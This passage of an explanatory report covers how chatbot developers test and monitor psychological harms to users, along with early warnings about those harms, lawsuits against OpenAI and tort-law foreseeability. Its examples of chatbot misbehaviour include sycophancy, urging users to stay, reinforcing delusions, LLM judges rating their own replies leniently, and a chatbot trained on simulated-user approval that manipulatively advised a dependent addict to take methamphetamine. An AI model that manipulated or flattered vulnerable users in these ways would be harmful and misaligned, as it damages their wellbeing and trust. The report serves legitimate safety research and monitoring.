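A single doctor's correlation with that panel would be √0.41, or 0.64. The judge's ratings therefore seem to match medical opinion at least as well as one doctor's do. But nine of the 11 doctors who gave a specialty were in family or general medicine, and specialists in psychosis might have rated the replies differently.

Agreement between LLM judges is weaker evidence. In SIM-VAIL, Anthropic and OpenAI judges' scores for whole conversations had a correlation of 0.91, but two models with similar training could make the same mistakes. Judges can also be lenient towards their own replies. According to the *Peer Review File*, each of four models rated its own replies as less concerning than the other three models did, by an average of 0.9 points on a ten-point scale. The gap was 1.76 points for Grok 4 and 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers should therefore avoid using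 a model to judge its own replies.

A judge's errors distort the measured rates of bad replies more than the ranking of models. Suppose a judge catches 95% of bad replies and wrongly flags 15% of good ones. A model that gives bad replies 10% of the time will appear to give them 23% of the time, and one that gives them 30% of the time will appear to give them 39% of the time. The ranking is right, but the first model's rate looks more than twice as high as it is. The ranking could also be wrong if the judge makes more errors with one model's style than with another's.

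The rankings from different methods partly agree. A Grok model did worst in SIM-VAIL and was among the worst in the replay test, while newer Claude and GPT models did comparatively well in both. This is only rough confirmation, because the tests used different model versions. Still, it suggests that developers can use these methods to predict which of two models is more likely to behave badly, even if they can't predict how often it will.

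### Linking test scores to what happens to users

Only a study of real users could show whether a bad test score predicts harm. It would need many versions of a chatbot, because each version has only one score on a given test. With five versions, even a correlation of 0.87 between scores and outcomes could be due to chance by the usual standard. With 20 versions, a correlation of 0.45 would be enough. The study might go like this:

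1. Score 20 versions with simulated users and replay tests, and publish the predicted ranking in advance.
2. Randomly assign 1,000 willing users to each version for three months, including people who already chat for hours a day.
3. With their permission, measure how often each version shows the tested behaviours in their conversations.
4. Measure their sleep, time with other people, emotional dependence and psychiatric symptoms at the start, at the end and six months later.
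5. Compare the test scores with the behaviour in real conversations, and that behaviour with the outcomes.

If the scores predicted behaviour but behaviour didn't predict outcomes, the developer would know that the tests were realistic but measured the wrong things. With 1,000 people per version, the study could detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the best and worst versions. But it could ethically include only versions that seemed safe enough to release, so their scores might be too similar to show much about how well the tests predict harm. Like the existing trials, it would also be too small to detect rare harms.

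No published study appears to have tested how well simulations or replayed conversations predict real harm. Researchers have mostly compared automated scores with expert opinion. For example, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) checks a suicide-safety test against clinicians' ratings of simulated conversations. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) comes closer, because it reports safety tests of a mental health chatbot and also followed 299 adults who used it for up to 12 months. But it covers only one chatbot, so it can't show that better test scores go with better outcomes.

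The four-week British trial of warm and cold chatbots may be the closest test of the whole prediction. Warmer versions scored far higher on a sycophancy test, and these higher scores predicted more attachment but no measurable decline in users' average mental health. Nobody has made this comparison among people who use a chatbot as much as Ruth did.

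## What can developers detect after release?

Drug trials include perhaps a few thousand people, so a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 will usually first appear after the drug goes on sale. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. In Britain, doctors and patients report suspected side effects to the Yellow Card scheme, which Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting to cover mental health harms linked to chatbots. The same reasoning applies to chatbots, since neither short trials nor simulations can show how often a rare or slow harm occurs.

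A chatbot company can log every message, so it knows exactly how much each person used the chatbot, but it seldom learns what happened to them. If Ruth went into hospital in week seven, the company would see only that she had stopped sending messages, as it would if she had found a job and lost interest. Drug regulators have the opposite problem. They hear about illness from doctors but may have only a rough idea of how many people took the drug, and for how long.

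### What a monitoring system needs

To detect a harm, developers must first define it precisely enough to count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the example of how many conversations per year involve an American user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. Outsiders can't determine that number from public data. A search of the OECD's incident monitor found eight full matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but most were reports of actual self-harm, lawsuits about it, or general accounts of how chatbots behave. The increase may reflect changes in press coverage as much as changes in chatbot behavior.

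A count also needs a denominator, such as the number of users or months of use. To study harm that emerges over long use, a company has to link each person's sessions and find out how that person is doing weeks later. It also has to decide in advance what to do if the count rises. If Adam Raine's family and OpenAI are both right about his case, OpenAI had a rising count of flagged messages and a response to single messages, but apparently no rule for responding more strongly as the count rose.

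### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form a distorted view of reality, replace their own moral judgement with the chatbot's, or hand over personal decisions and actions to it. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and the researchers worked from automated summaries instead of reading the chats.

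About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. A company with limited resources could therefore review conversations about relationships and lifestyle first.

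The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Most of these users still held the belief, so a company that waited for complaints would miss their cases.

User ratings would be even more misleading. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The rise came shortly after new Claude models were released, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

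The rates are approximate. The screening model kept almost 90% of relevant conversations, and the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always output "mild" would meet it for every human rating except "severe".

The bigger limitation for detecting harm that develops over time is that the researchers analysed each conversation separately. Ruth might contribute sixty conversations, nearly all rated "none" or "mild", and the study could not show that they came from one person who was running out of savings.

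### Counting risky replies

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, describe a method that could follow risk over time. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, argue that a company can't observe psychological harm directly, because it depends on the user's circumstances and on many replies together. It can observe the chatbot's replies, and it can change them. They therefore built a detector for eight behaviours:

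- claiming to be conscious
- claiming to have emotions
- claiming to have a body
- claiming human experiences, such as a childhood
- urging the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake
- presenting itself as better than, or a substitute for, human relationships
- promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence
- helping the user to invade someone else's privacy

The detector uses a simple statistical model for each behaviour to pick out replies that might show it. An LLM judge then checks only those replies, and the detector flags a reply if the judge agrees. The researchers trained the statistical models on 47,062 replies, most of which they had provoked with test prompts, and tested the whole detector on replies that a person had labelled. On average across the eight behaviours, 86% of its flags were correct (precision 0.86), and it missed about a quarter of the real instances (recall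 0.76).

The first stage cut calls to the LLM judge by 97% on a sample of 10,066 replies from WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, which makes the method affordable. But precision may be lower in ordinary traffic, where the behaviours are much rarer than in the test set. The human labels also came from a single person.

Akpinar and colleagues then ran the detector on 6,237 replies from the DelusionEval conversations. It flagged 14.9% of them, compared with 1.5% in WildChat. After it flagged a reply for one behaviour, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as average to get the same flag, with the highest ratio for urging the user to stay.

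Clustering doesn't show that one risky reply leads to another. Suppose a chatbot claims to have emotions in a random half of its replies in one conversation out of five, and never in the other four. If the conversations are equally long, 10% of all replies get flagged. The reply after a flagged one has a 50% chance of being flagged too, five times the average, although no reply has influenced the next. DelusionEval's focus on stretches with many bad replies would add to the clustering. The cause may not matter much for monitoring, though, because ten flags in one person's conversation are more worrying than ten spread over ten people.

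### From flags to harm

Nobody has yet shown that people whose chatbots collect many of these flags fare worse than similar people whose chatbots collect few. Akpinar and colleagues say showing this would require a separate study that follows users over time.

The detector will probably flag some harmless conversations and miss some harmful ones. In conversations with Replika, an LLM judge working alone flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a body, and many of these contained role-play stage directions, such as descriptions of a hug. Many people enjoy such stories without being harmed. Ruth's chatbot never claimed to be alive or asked her to stay. It told her that rest was a reasonable choice, which is not one of the eight behaviours, so the detector could have run for all six weeks without flagging anything.

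A company could instead try to estimate a user's state from what she writes, for example by having a model score her messages for loneliness. Mitchell and colleagues see some promise in this but warn that, without proper validation, such scores are weak approximations that may not hold in other settings. The company would also need to check the scores against users' own reports, so it would still have to ask some users how they were.

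### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", short factual notes about warning signs in earlier ChatGPT conversations. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests across several conversations, the share of safe responses rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases about harming others. The announcement doesn't give the starting rates, so the 39% increase could be from 30% to 42% or from 70% to 97%.

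The summaries bring one person's sessions together, which the Claude study could not do. But OpenAI uses them only to look for signs of self-harm and violence, and they are not meant to detect other changes, such as a user no longer seeing her friends.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users name a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and a small team of trained reviewers examines the case. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason but no details of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour and acknowledges that an alert may not reflect exactly what the user is going through.

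Companies have also begun to test for risks that build gradually before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI ran these tests with and without a safeguard that combines signals from several conversations. The system card also reports a test of emotional reliance for users under 18, on which the model did better than its predecessor. OpenAI says it keeps monitoring these safety categories after launch.

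Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) describes conversations in which simulated users gradually steer the model towards harm. The model passes a conversation only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and the company lists holding to a judgement over a long conversation as an area for improvement.

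Developers can also use monitoring to inform training. Anthropic studied how people ask Claude for personal guidance, using a million conversations from March and April 2026, and drew on such work when it trained Claude Opus 4.7. The new model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic filtered the sample for unique users, which left about 639,000 conversations. This is sensible for counting people, but it removes the repeat visits that would show whether someone was getting worse.

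### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot in a given week and one in 1,000 is in a crisis. A detector catches 95% of the people in crisis and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It correctly flags 9,500 of the 10,000 people in crisis, but it also flags 99,900 of the 9,990,000 who are not. Only 8.7% of its flags are correct. In general,

share of flags that are correct = *sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

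where *p* is the share of users in crisis, *s* the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other users that it wrongly flags. With the same detector, the result depends heavily on how rare the crisis is:

| Users in crisis | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Human review removes most of the wrong flags but takes a lot of work. If reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, 63% of the confirmed cases are real. But they have to read 109,400 cases a week, which at ten minutes each would occupy about 450 people full time. A company with a small team has to raise the detector's threshold and miss more people, or offer the service only to those who sign up.

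Waiting for a second flag may help too. If crises lasted long enough and errors were independent from week to week, about 90% of users flagged two weeks in a row would be in crisis. But a novelist writing about suicide might set off the detector every week. If the same 1% of users caused all the false alarms, waiting for a second flag would remove none of them.

The same detector is far more useful for comparing versions of a chatbot. Suppose an update doubled the number of people in crisis to 20,000. The weekly total of flags would rise from 109,400 to 118,800, and with this many users, chance alone would rarely change it by even 1,000. The company would know something had changed even though most flags were still wrong. News of a celebrity's suicide could cause a similar rise, so the company should give the update to a random half of users first and compare the two halves.

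### False alarms, privacy and clumsy intervention

In the one-in-1,000 example, there are ten or eleven false alarms for every correct flag. An automatic response is worthwhile only if it helps the person in crisis more than it harms the ten or eleven others combined. Suggesting a break or mentioning a helpline probably passes that test. Contacting a relative or closing an account needs much stronger evidence, which is a good reason for OpenAI's human review.

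Even a correct flag can lead to a bad response. Morrin compares a chatbot that abruptly stops talking when suicide comes up to a psychotherapist who walks out of the room. People who leave therapy early tend to do worse, and unplanned disconnections from crisis lines can interrupt efforts to calm the caller. As Morrin notes, this doesn't prove that any particular chatbot rule is harmful. People may leave therapy because they are already getting worse. Morrin proposes supervised experiments that compare different ways for a chatbot to end a conversation.

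Someone who knows that software is scanning her messages for suicidal thoughts may stop mentioning them. Errors in the notes that ChatGPT keeps about users could also affect later conversations. OpenAI's safety summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to a user without her knowing why.

Akpinar and colleagues try to limit the intrusion by scoring only the chatbot's replies. They also recommend encrypting the results, deleting them as soon as possible and never using them to judge individual users. These protections are reasonable, but a company that followed them strictly could not notice that one person had been getting worse for six weeks. As a possible compromise, the company could keep a running count of each account's flagged replies, without the text, and use it only for mild steps such as making the chatbot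 more cautious.

Failing to monitor also harms people, although the harm is harder to see. In the example, a company without a detector would avoid 99,900 false alarms a week but miss all 10,000 people in crisis. It would also have no early sign if an update doubled the number of people in crisis, and might first learn of the increase through a legal claim.

### Sharing the data

Neither AI companies nor hospitals can measure the harm alone, because companies have the conversations and hospitals have the outcomes. Morrin proposes that clinicians file brief reports of suspected cases and invite patients to donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers could link the transcripts to later hospital admissions, changes of medication and self-harm. Identifiers would stay separate from the chats, and researchers would work in secure research environments. Au Yeung and colleagues add that secure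 conversation logs could help investigators reconstruct a chatbot's role in a harmful act, as a flight recorder does after a crash.

Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers and public health authorities anonymised data on adverse events, and to publish the results of their safety experiments whatever the outcome. They also ask for data on borderline cases, in which someone's use looked worrying but led to no reported harm. Case collections leave out these cases, and researchers need them to find out how well long hours and late-night use predict harm.

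## What had developers been warned of, and when?

Whether companies should have started collecting such data sooner depends partly on what researchers had already told them and what their own staff had noticed. People have warned about attachment to chatbots for as long as chatbots have existed. But a developer can be correctly warned about a kind of harm without learning how it arises or how often.

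### From ELIZA to the first reported death

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that even brief use could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He was referring to their belief that the program understood them, not to psychosis. *Situating Vulnerability* traces similar concerns through later work, including Sherry Turkle's 2011 argument that a predictable machine can displace human relationships.

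The first detailed warning about large language models came mainly from researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) expected people to trust human-like chatbots too much and to ask them for psychotherapy. They noted that people respond socially to such chatbots even when they know the chatbot is a machine. They also compared chatbots to video recommender systems, which earlier research had found to "induce excessive use behaviour".

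Weidinger and colleagues labelled bad medical advice an "observed risk" but overreliance an "anticipated risk", whose likelihood they said needed further analysis. In a 2020 test, a chatbot based on GPT-3 had endorsed a fictitious patient's suicide. Developers already had an example of a single dangerous reply, but only a prediction of overreliance.

Evidence from users came a year later, in a paper published online in December 2022. Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for Replika users. They found harm linked to emotional dependence, and some users felt that the chatbot had needs they had to look after. Forum posts can't show how common this was.

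In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. He had been extremely anxious about climate change, and his widow said he would still be alive without those conversations. This was the first widely reported death linked to a companion chatbot. One family's account could not establish the cause, but after the report developers could no longer treat such a death as hypothetical.

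Two further warnings that year concerned users' beliefs. In August, Østergaard, who later worked on the Danish patient records, asked in an editorial whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He suggested that the conflict between knowing that a chatbot is a machine and feeling that someone is there could feed a delusion. In October, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that training on human preferences can favour answers that match a user's beliefs over true ones. This tendency later looked like part of the mechanism behind the kind of harm Østergaard had raised.

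### The GPT-4o system card

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Four days later, in *Beyond static AI evaluations*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should test how models affect people as well as what the models write. Their co-author Lama Ahmad worked at OpenAI. The paper listed friendships and romances with AI among the effects that fixed sets of questions can't assess, and noted that a ten-message dialogue might give a different result from a single message.

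This was the first version of the paper that later described "interaction harms". It focused on bringing human users into tests and left feedback loops between user and model largely to future research. The retitled version dates from 27 April 2025, so citing its text as a May 2024 warning would date the warning almost a year too early.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published on 8 August 2024, is the most important document in the record because it contains the developer's own warning. During early testing, OpenAI had seen people use language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company said these instances seemed benign but called for more research into "how these effects might manifest over longer periods of time". It wrote that people who bonded with the model might need less human contact, which could help the lonely but harm healthy relationships.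 It also noted that a model that remembers details and completes tasks creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence".

That passage covers the kind of harm and some of the mechanism, but it does not mention delusions or sycophancy and gives no figures. According to the same document, OpenAI went further with a risk it had decided to measure. To test whether GPT-4o's voice could change political opinions, it surveyed more than 3,800 people and followed up a week later. Persuasion was one of four categories in the company's framework for severe risks and had set thresholds. Emotional reliance had no threshold, and OpenAI promised only to study it further.

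OpenAI partly kept that promise through its four-week trial with MIT. But a year after the system card, it still had no standard release test for emotional reliance. The press had covered the warning when the card came out, for example in TechRadar's *OpenAI is worried that ChatGPT-4o users are developing feelings for the chatbot*.

In November 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* gave a more exact warning about the mechanism. Micah Carroll of Berkeley and colleagues, including Google's head of AI safety, trained chatbots to win the approval of simulated users. One chatbot, playing a therapist, advised a recovering addict to take methamphetamine. According to The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025), it did so only when its memory indicated that he depended on its guidance. The newspaper adds that OpenAI's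 April 2025 update used versions of the same methods.

| Date | Warning | Kind of harm | Mechanism | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Weizenbaum | Partly: false belief in being understood | Partly | No |
| December 2021 | Weidinger and colleagues | Yes: overreliance, excessive use | Partly | No |
| December 2022 | Laestadius and colleagues | Yes: emotional dependence | Partly | No |
| March 2023 | Death in Belgium | Yes: suicide after weeks of use | No | No |
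| August 2023 | Østergaard | Yes: delusions | Partly | No |
| October 2023 | Anthropic and others | No | Yes: sycophancy from training | No |
| May 2024 | Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes: effects of AI relationships | Partly | No |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Yes: emotional reliance | Partly: voice, memory | No |
| November 2024 | Carroll and colleagues | Partly: bad advice to dependent users | Yes: training on approval | No |

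### What the lawsuits allege

Plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knew more than it published. In the Raine family's complaint, Edelson PC alleges that the company moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat a Google event and cut months of planned safety testing to one week. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, this is evidence that OpenAI rushed the launch, but not necessarily that it knew about the risks of long use.

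The complaint also compares two scores from a document that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% with single prompts but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The lower score may partly reflect harder test cases, and a result published in 2025 can't show what OpenAI knew in 2024. According to the complaint, OpenAI discovered that its safeguards weaken in long conversations either before it launched GPT-4o or in the months afterwards. The date matters because Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly only in September 2024.

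Harrison Dupré reports in *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death* that until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines told the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. The guidelines then changed to tell it to give users space to feel heard, offer crisis resources where applicable and not quit the conversation. The lead lawyer for the teen's family expects to prove that OpenAI weakened its safeguards with "full knowledge" that people would die. But OpenAI might also have made the change because it feared that an abrupt refusal would hurt a person in distress, so we can't tell from the text alone what it expected.

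Allan Brooks's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT "would cause some users to suffer depression and psychosis". That allegation goes well beyond the system card's passage on emotional reliance. Florida, which sued in June 2026, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Eight more states sued that October. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that these suits cite whistleblowers and other internal critics as evidence that the company should have known of the dangers.

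OpenAI attributes Raine's death partly to his "unforeseeable use" of the product, according to TechSpot. It also argues that he broke its terms of service, which forbid asking for advice about self-harm. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because a company that bans a use has presumably foreseen it. OpenAI could still reply that it foresaw requests for such advice but not months of increasingly frequent conversations. In response to the eight states, it said that no system can be perfect and that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

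### What social media could have taught developers

The states' claims closely resemble those that Meta settled in August 2026, and many people argue that chatbot companies should have learned from social media. Li and colleagues examined that comparison in October 2026.

Some lessons from social media carry over well to chatbots. Every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole stays narrow, just as each reply to Ruth was acceptable. Feedback also changes what people do next. In a 2021 study, users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. A 2020 study of adolescents found that social media use was associated with better momentary wellbeing for some, worse for others and little difference for the rest. Both studies appeared before ChatGPT, so its developers had reason to track individual users over time from the start.

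The size of the effects seen with feeds can't be assumed to hold for chatbots. Unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer the user's latest objection, remember it next week and apply it to a different part of the user's life. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this strengthens the feedback loop. The loop could also be weaker in some ways. The outrage study involved approval from other people, and a machine's approval may have less effect.

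Outsiders are also less likely to notice harm early than they are with social media, because researchers can see public posts and likes but not private chats. Carroll told The Washington Post that if a chatbot behaved badly towards a small fraction of users, only the company could detect it. Li and colleagues cite evidence that showing people opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, so the obvious remedy of making chatbots argue more might make matters worse.

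### Hindsight and forgotten warnings

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In a 1995 experiment, Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Others received the same evidence but were told that a flood had happened, and a majority of them found the city negligent for not taking precautions. Someone who reads the GPT-4o system card after reading about Adam Raine is also judging in hindsight.

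Selecting warnings after the fact makes this worse. Suppose researchers publish 40 warnings about a technology, each with a one-in-ten chance of coming true. If the warnings are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5%. Afterwards, anyone can find a dated document that predicted the harm and overlook the 36 or so warnings that were wrong. Weidinger and colleagues used the same "anticipated risk" label for disinformation, email scams, mass surveillance, job losses and damage to artists' livelihoods, so the label gave developers no reason to start with emotional reliance.

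Many warnings about new media have come to little. Amy Orben recounts in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) that an American paediatrician concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared it would be misused, then released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Even Carroll, whose warnings proved right, said in 2025 that he hadn't expected major companies to adopt the methods he had studied as quickly as they did.

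There was also early evidence of benefit. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published in January 2024, 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Like most of the evidence of harm, the survey had no comparison group. Li and colleagues cite research in which people used an AI companion for a week and felt less lonely just after using it. Such relief does not rule out later dependence, since it gives people a reason to come back, but a developer in 2024 could reasonably have believed that companionship would do more good than harm.

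These objections are stronger against the claim that developers should have expected particular deaths than against the claim that they should have looked for harm. A one-in-ten chance of serious harm justifies a cheap test on a product with hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI had said that emotional reliance needed more study.

### What a careful developer could have known

At the start of 2023, when ChatGPT was a month old, a careful developer could have known that people confide in chatbots and that some Replika users had become dependent on theirs. A company selling companionship could already have foreseen emotional dependence as a kind of harm. This harm was less obvious for a company selling a general assistant, and neither company had good grounds for predicting three-week delusional spirals. Either could have surveyed a sample of its regular users every few months.

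By August 2024, the developer would also have known of a reported death, a psychiatrist's warning about delusions and evidence that training encourages sycophancy. Microsoft had capped the length of Bing chats more than a year earlier. This information was public but scattered, and nobody had yet studied long delusional conversations message by message. Still, a developer could already have tested for sycophancy and emotional reliance by writing suitable prompts and grading the replies.

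By late 2025, developers could not plausibly have been unaware of this kind of harm. OpenAI had withdrawn a sycophantic update, acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and estimated how many users showed signs of crisis each week. In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to Character.AI's maker and other companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. A careful developer would have known the main suspected mechanisms and roughly how many users were in distress, but not how many of those users would have been just as ill without a chatbot.

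## How does tort law decide whether a gradual harm was foreseeable?

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury, and most claims about careless conduct are negligence claims. Lawfare lists the usual elements of negligence as duty, breach, factual and proximate cause, and injury. Foreseeability matters to duty, breach and proximate cause, in a different way for each.

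Courts care most about whether a developer could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. They also need a rough idea of how often it would occur to judge how much care was reasonable. They seldom require anyone to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen, and it is usually enough that the victim belonged to a group at risk.

American negligence law comes mainly from court decisions and varies between states. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises it in Restatements, which are influential but bind nobody until a court adopts them. The institute adopted the Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm in 2010, according to Steenson (2023).

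### Duty, breach and scope of liability

A duty is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards someone. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. The majority of New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. The dissenting judge thought everyone owes a general duty of care, and that foreseeability should limit liability only at the later stage of proximate cause.

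Courts still disagree about the role of foreseeability. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that most states consider it when deciding whether a duty exists, while Arizona, Wisconsin and a few others do not. California, where Adam Raine's family sued, considers whether the general category of conduct makes harm foreseeable, not the details of one accident. Under the Third Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of care, and a judge may make an exception only for a stated reason of principle or policy. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, describes this approach as partly a way to protect the jury's role. Judges decide duty and juries normally decide breach, so a judge who finds "no duty" because the harm was unforeseeable prevents the jury from deciding breach.

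English courts follow earlier decisions on duty of care where they can. In new situations, they consider foreseeability, how close the parties' relationship was, and whether a duty would be fair. Judges also decide breach and causation, since juries almost never hear negligence cases.

A defendant breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would. Section 3 of the Third Restatement lists the main considerations as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. The defendant need not have foreseen the risk if a reasonable person would have. A comment on this section adds that reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely an injury is, so failing to investigate doesn't always excuse a company.

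Whether a defendant breached their duty of care depends on the risk when they acted, regardless of the harm that followed. Abungu repeats an example in which two equally drunk friends drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent. Similarly, a developer who skipped a reasonable test was careless even if no user was harmed.

Proximate cause, which the Third Restatement calls scope of liability and English lawyers call remoteness, limits which consequences a careless defendant has to pay for. Reynolds and Scales (2010) quote the American rule, under which a defendant is liable only for "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Zipursky gives the standard example of a father who hands his child a loaded gun, which she drops on someone's foot, breaking a toe. Handing it over was negligent because the gun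 might go off, and the broken toe did not result from that risk. A person could easily have foreseen that a child might drop something heavy, so a harm can be foreseeable and still fall outside the scope of liability. Similarly, a company that failed to test how its chatbot responds to despair would not have to pay for a user's sore wrists.

### How broadly to describe the harm

Much of the law on remoteness comes from a case about a fire in Sydney Harbour. The crew of a ship, the *Wagon Mound*, let furnace oil leak into the water, where it caught fire during welding and damaged a wharf. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, though they should have expected it to foul the wharf. In 1961 the Privy Council, then a final court of appeal for Australia, held that foreseeable damage of one kind did not make the defendants liable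 for unforeseeable damage of another kind.

The owners of two other ships sued over the same fire and presented different evidence. In 1966 the Privy Council held that the engineer of the ship that spilled the oil should have known there was a small risk of fire, and that a reasonable person would not have ignored a risk so easy to prevent. The same fire had been ruled unforeseeable in the earlier case. A later claimant with better evidence of what a chatbot company knew might also win where an earlier one had lost.

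Whether the exact sequence of events was foreseeable matters less than whether the type of harm was. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, its vapour exploded, and an eight-year-old boy suffered severe burns. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability.

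The extent of the injury does not have to be foreseeable either. Under the thin-skull rule, which applies in England and America, a defendant who causes a foreseeable injury pays for all of it, even if the victim was unusually fragile. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned a worker's lip and triggered a fatal cancer he was already prone to. His employer was liable for his death because the burn was foreseeable.

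Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council left a rotting boat on its land, and two teenagers jacked it up to repair it. It fell on one of them. The courts agreed on these facts, but the Court of Appeal thought the council should have foreseen only that children might climb on the boat and fall through the planks. The House of Lords restored the trial judge's broader finding that children might foreseeably meddle with the boat and get hurt, so the injured boy won.

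American courts face the same choice. Abungu cites a Connecticut decision under which the test is whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", and notes that plaintiffs describe the risk in general terms while defendants stress the particular chain of events. If a man became psychotic after five weeks with a chatbot, he would argue that heavy use had harmed him psychologically, a risk people had predicted for years. The company would argue that nobody had predicted a first psychotic episode caused by talking about prime numbers.

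Courts have no formula for deciding how specifically to describe a harm. CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability*, a chapter of an open legal casebook, says that judges are commonly making policy when they decide such questions. "Any psychological harm" seems too broad, because it would cover almost anything that upset a user. "Delusions about prime numbers" seems too narrow, because it treats the way the harm happened as part of the kind of harm. "Delusions reinforced over long use" would be a reasonable description between the two.

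### Defective products and missing warnings

An injured person may also be able to sue under product liability. This could be easier than suing for negligence because some product claims don't require proof that the manufacturer was careless. Courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

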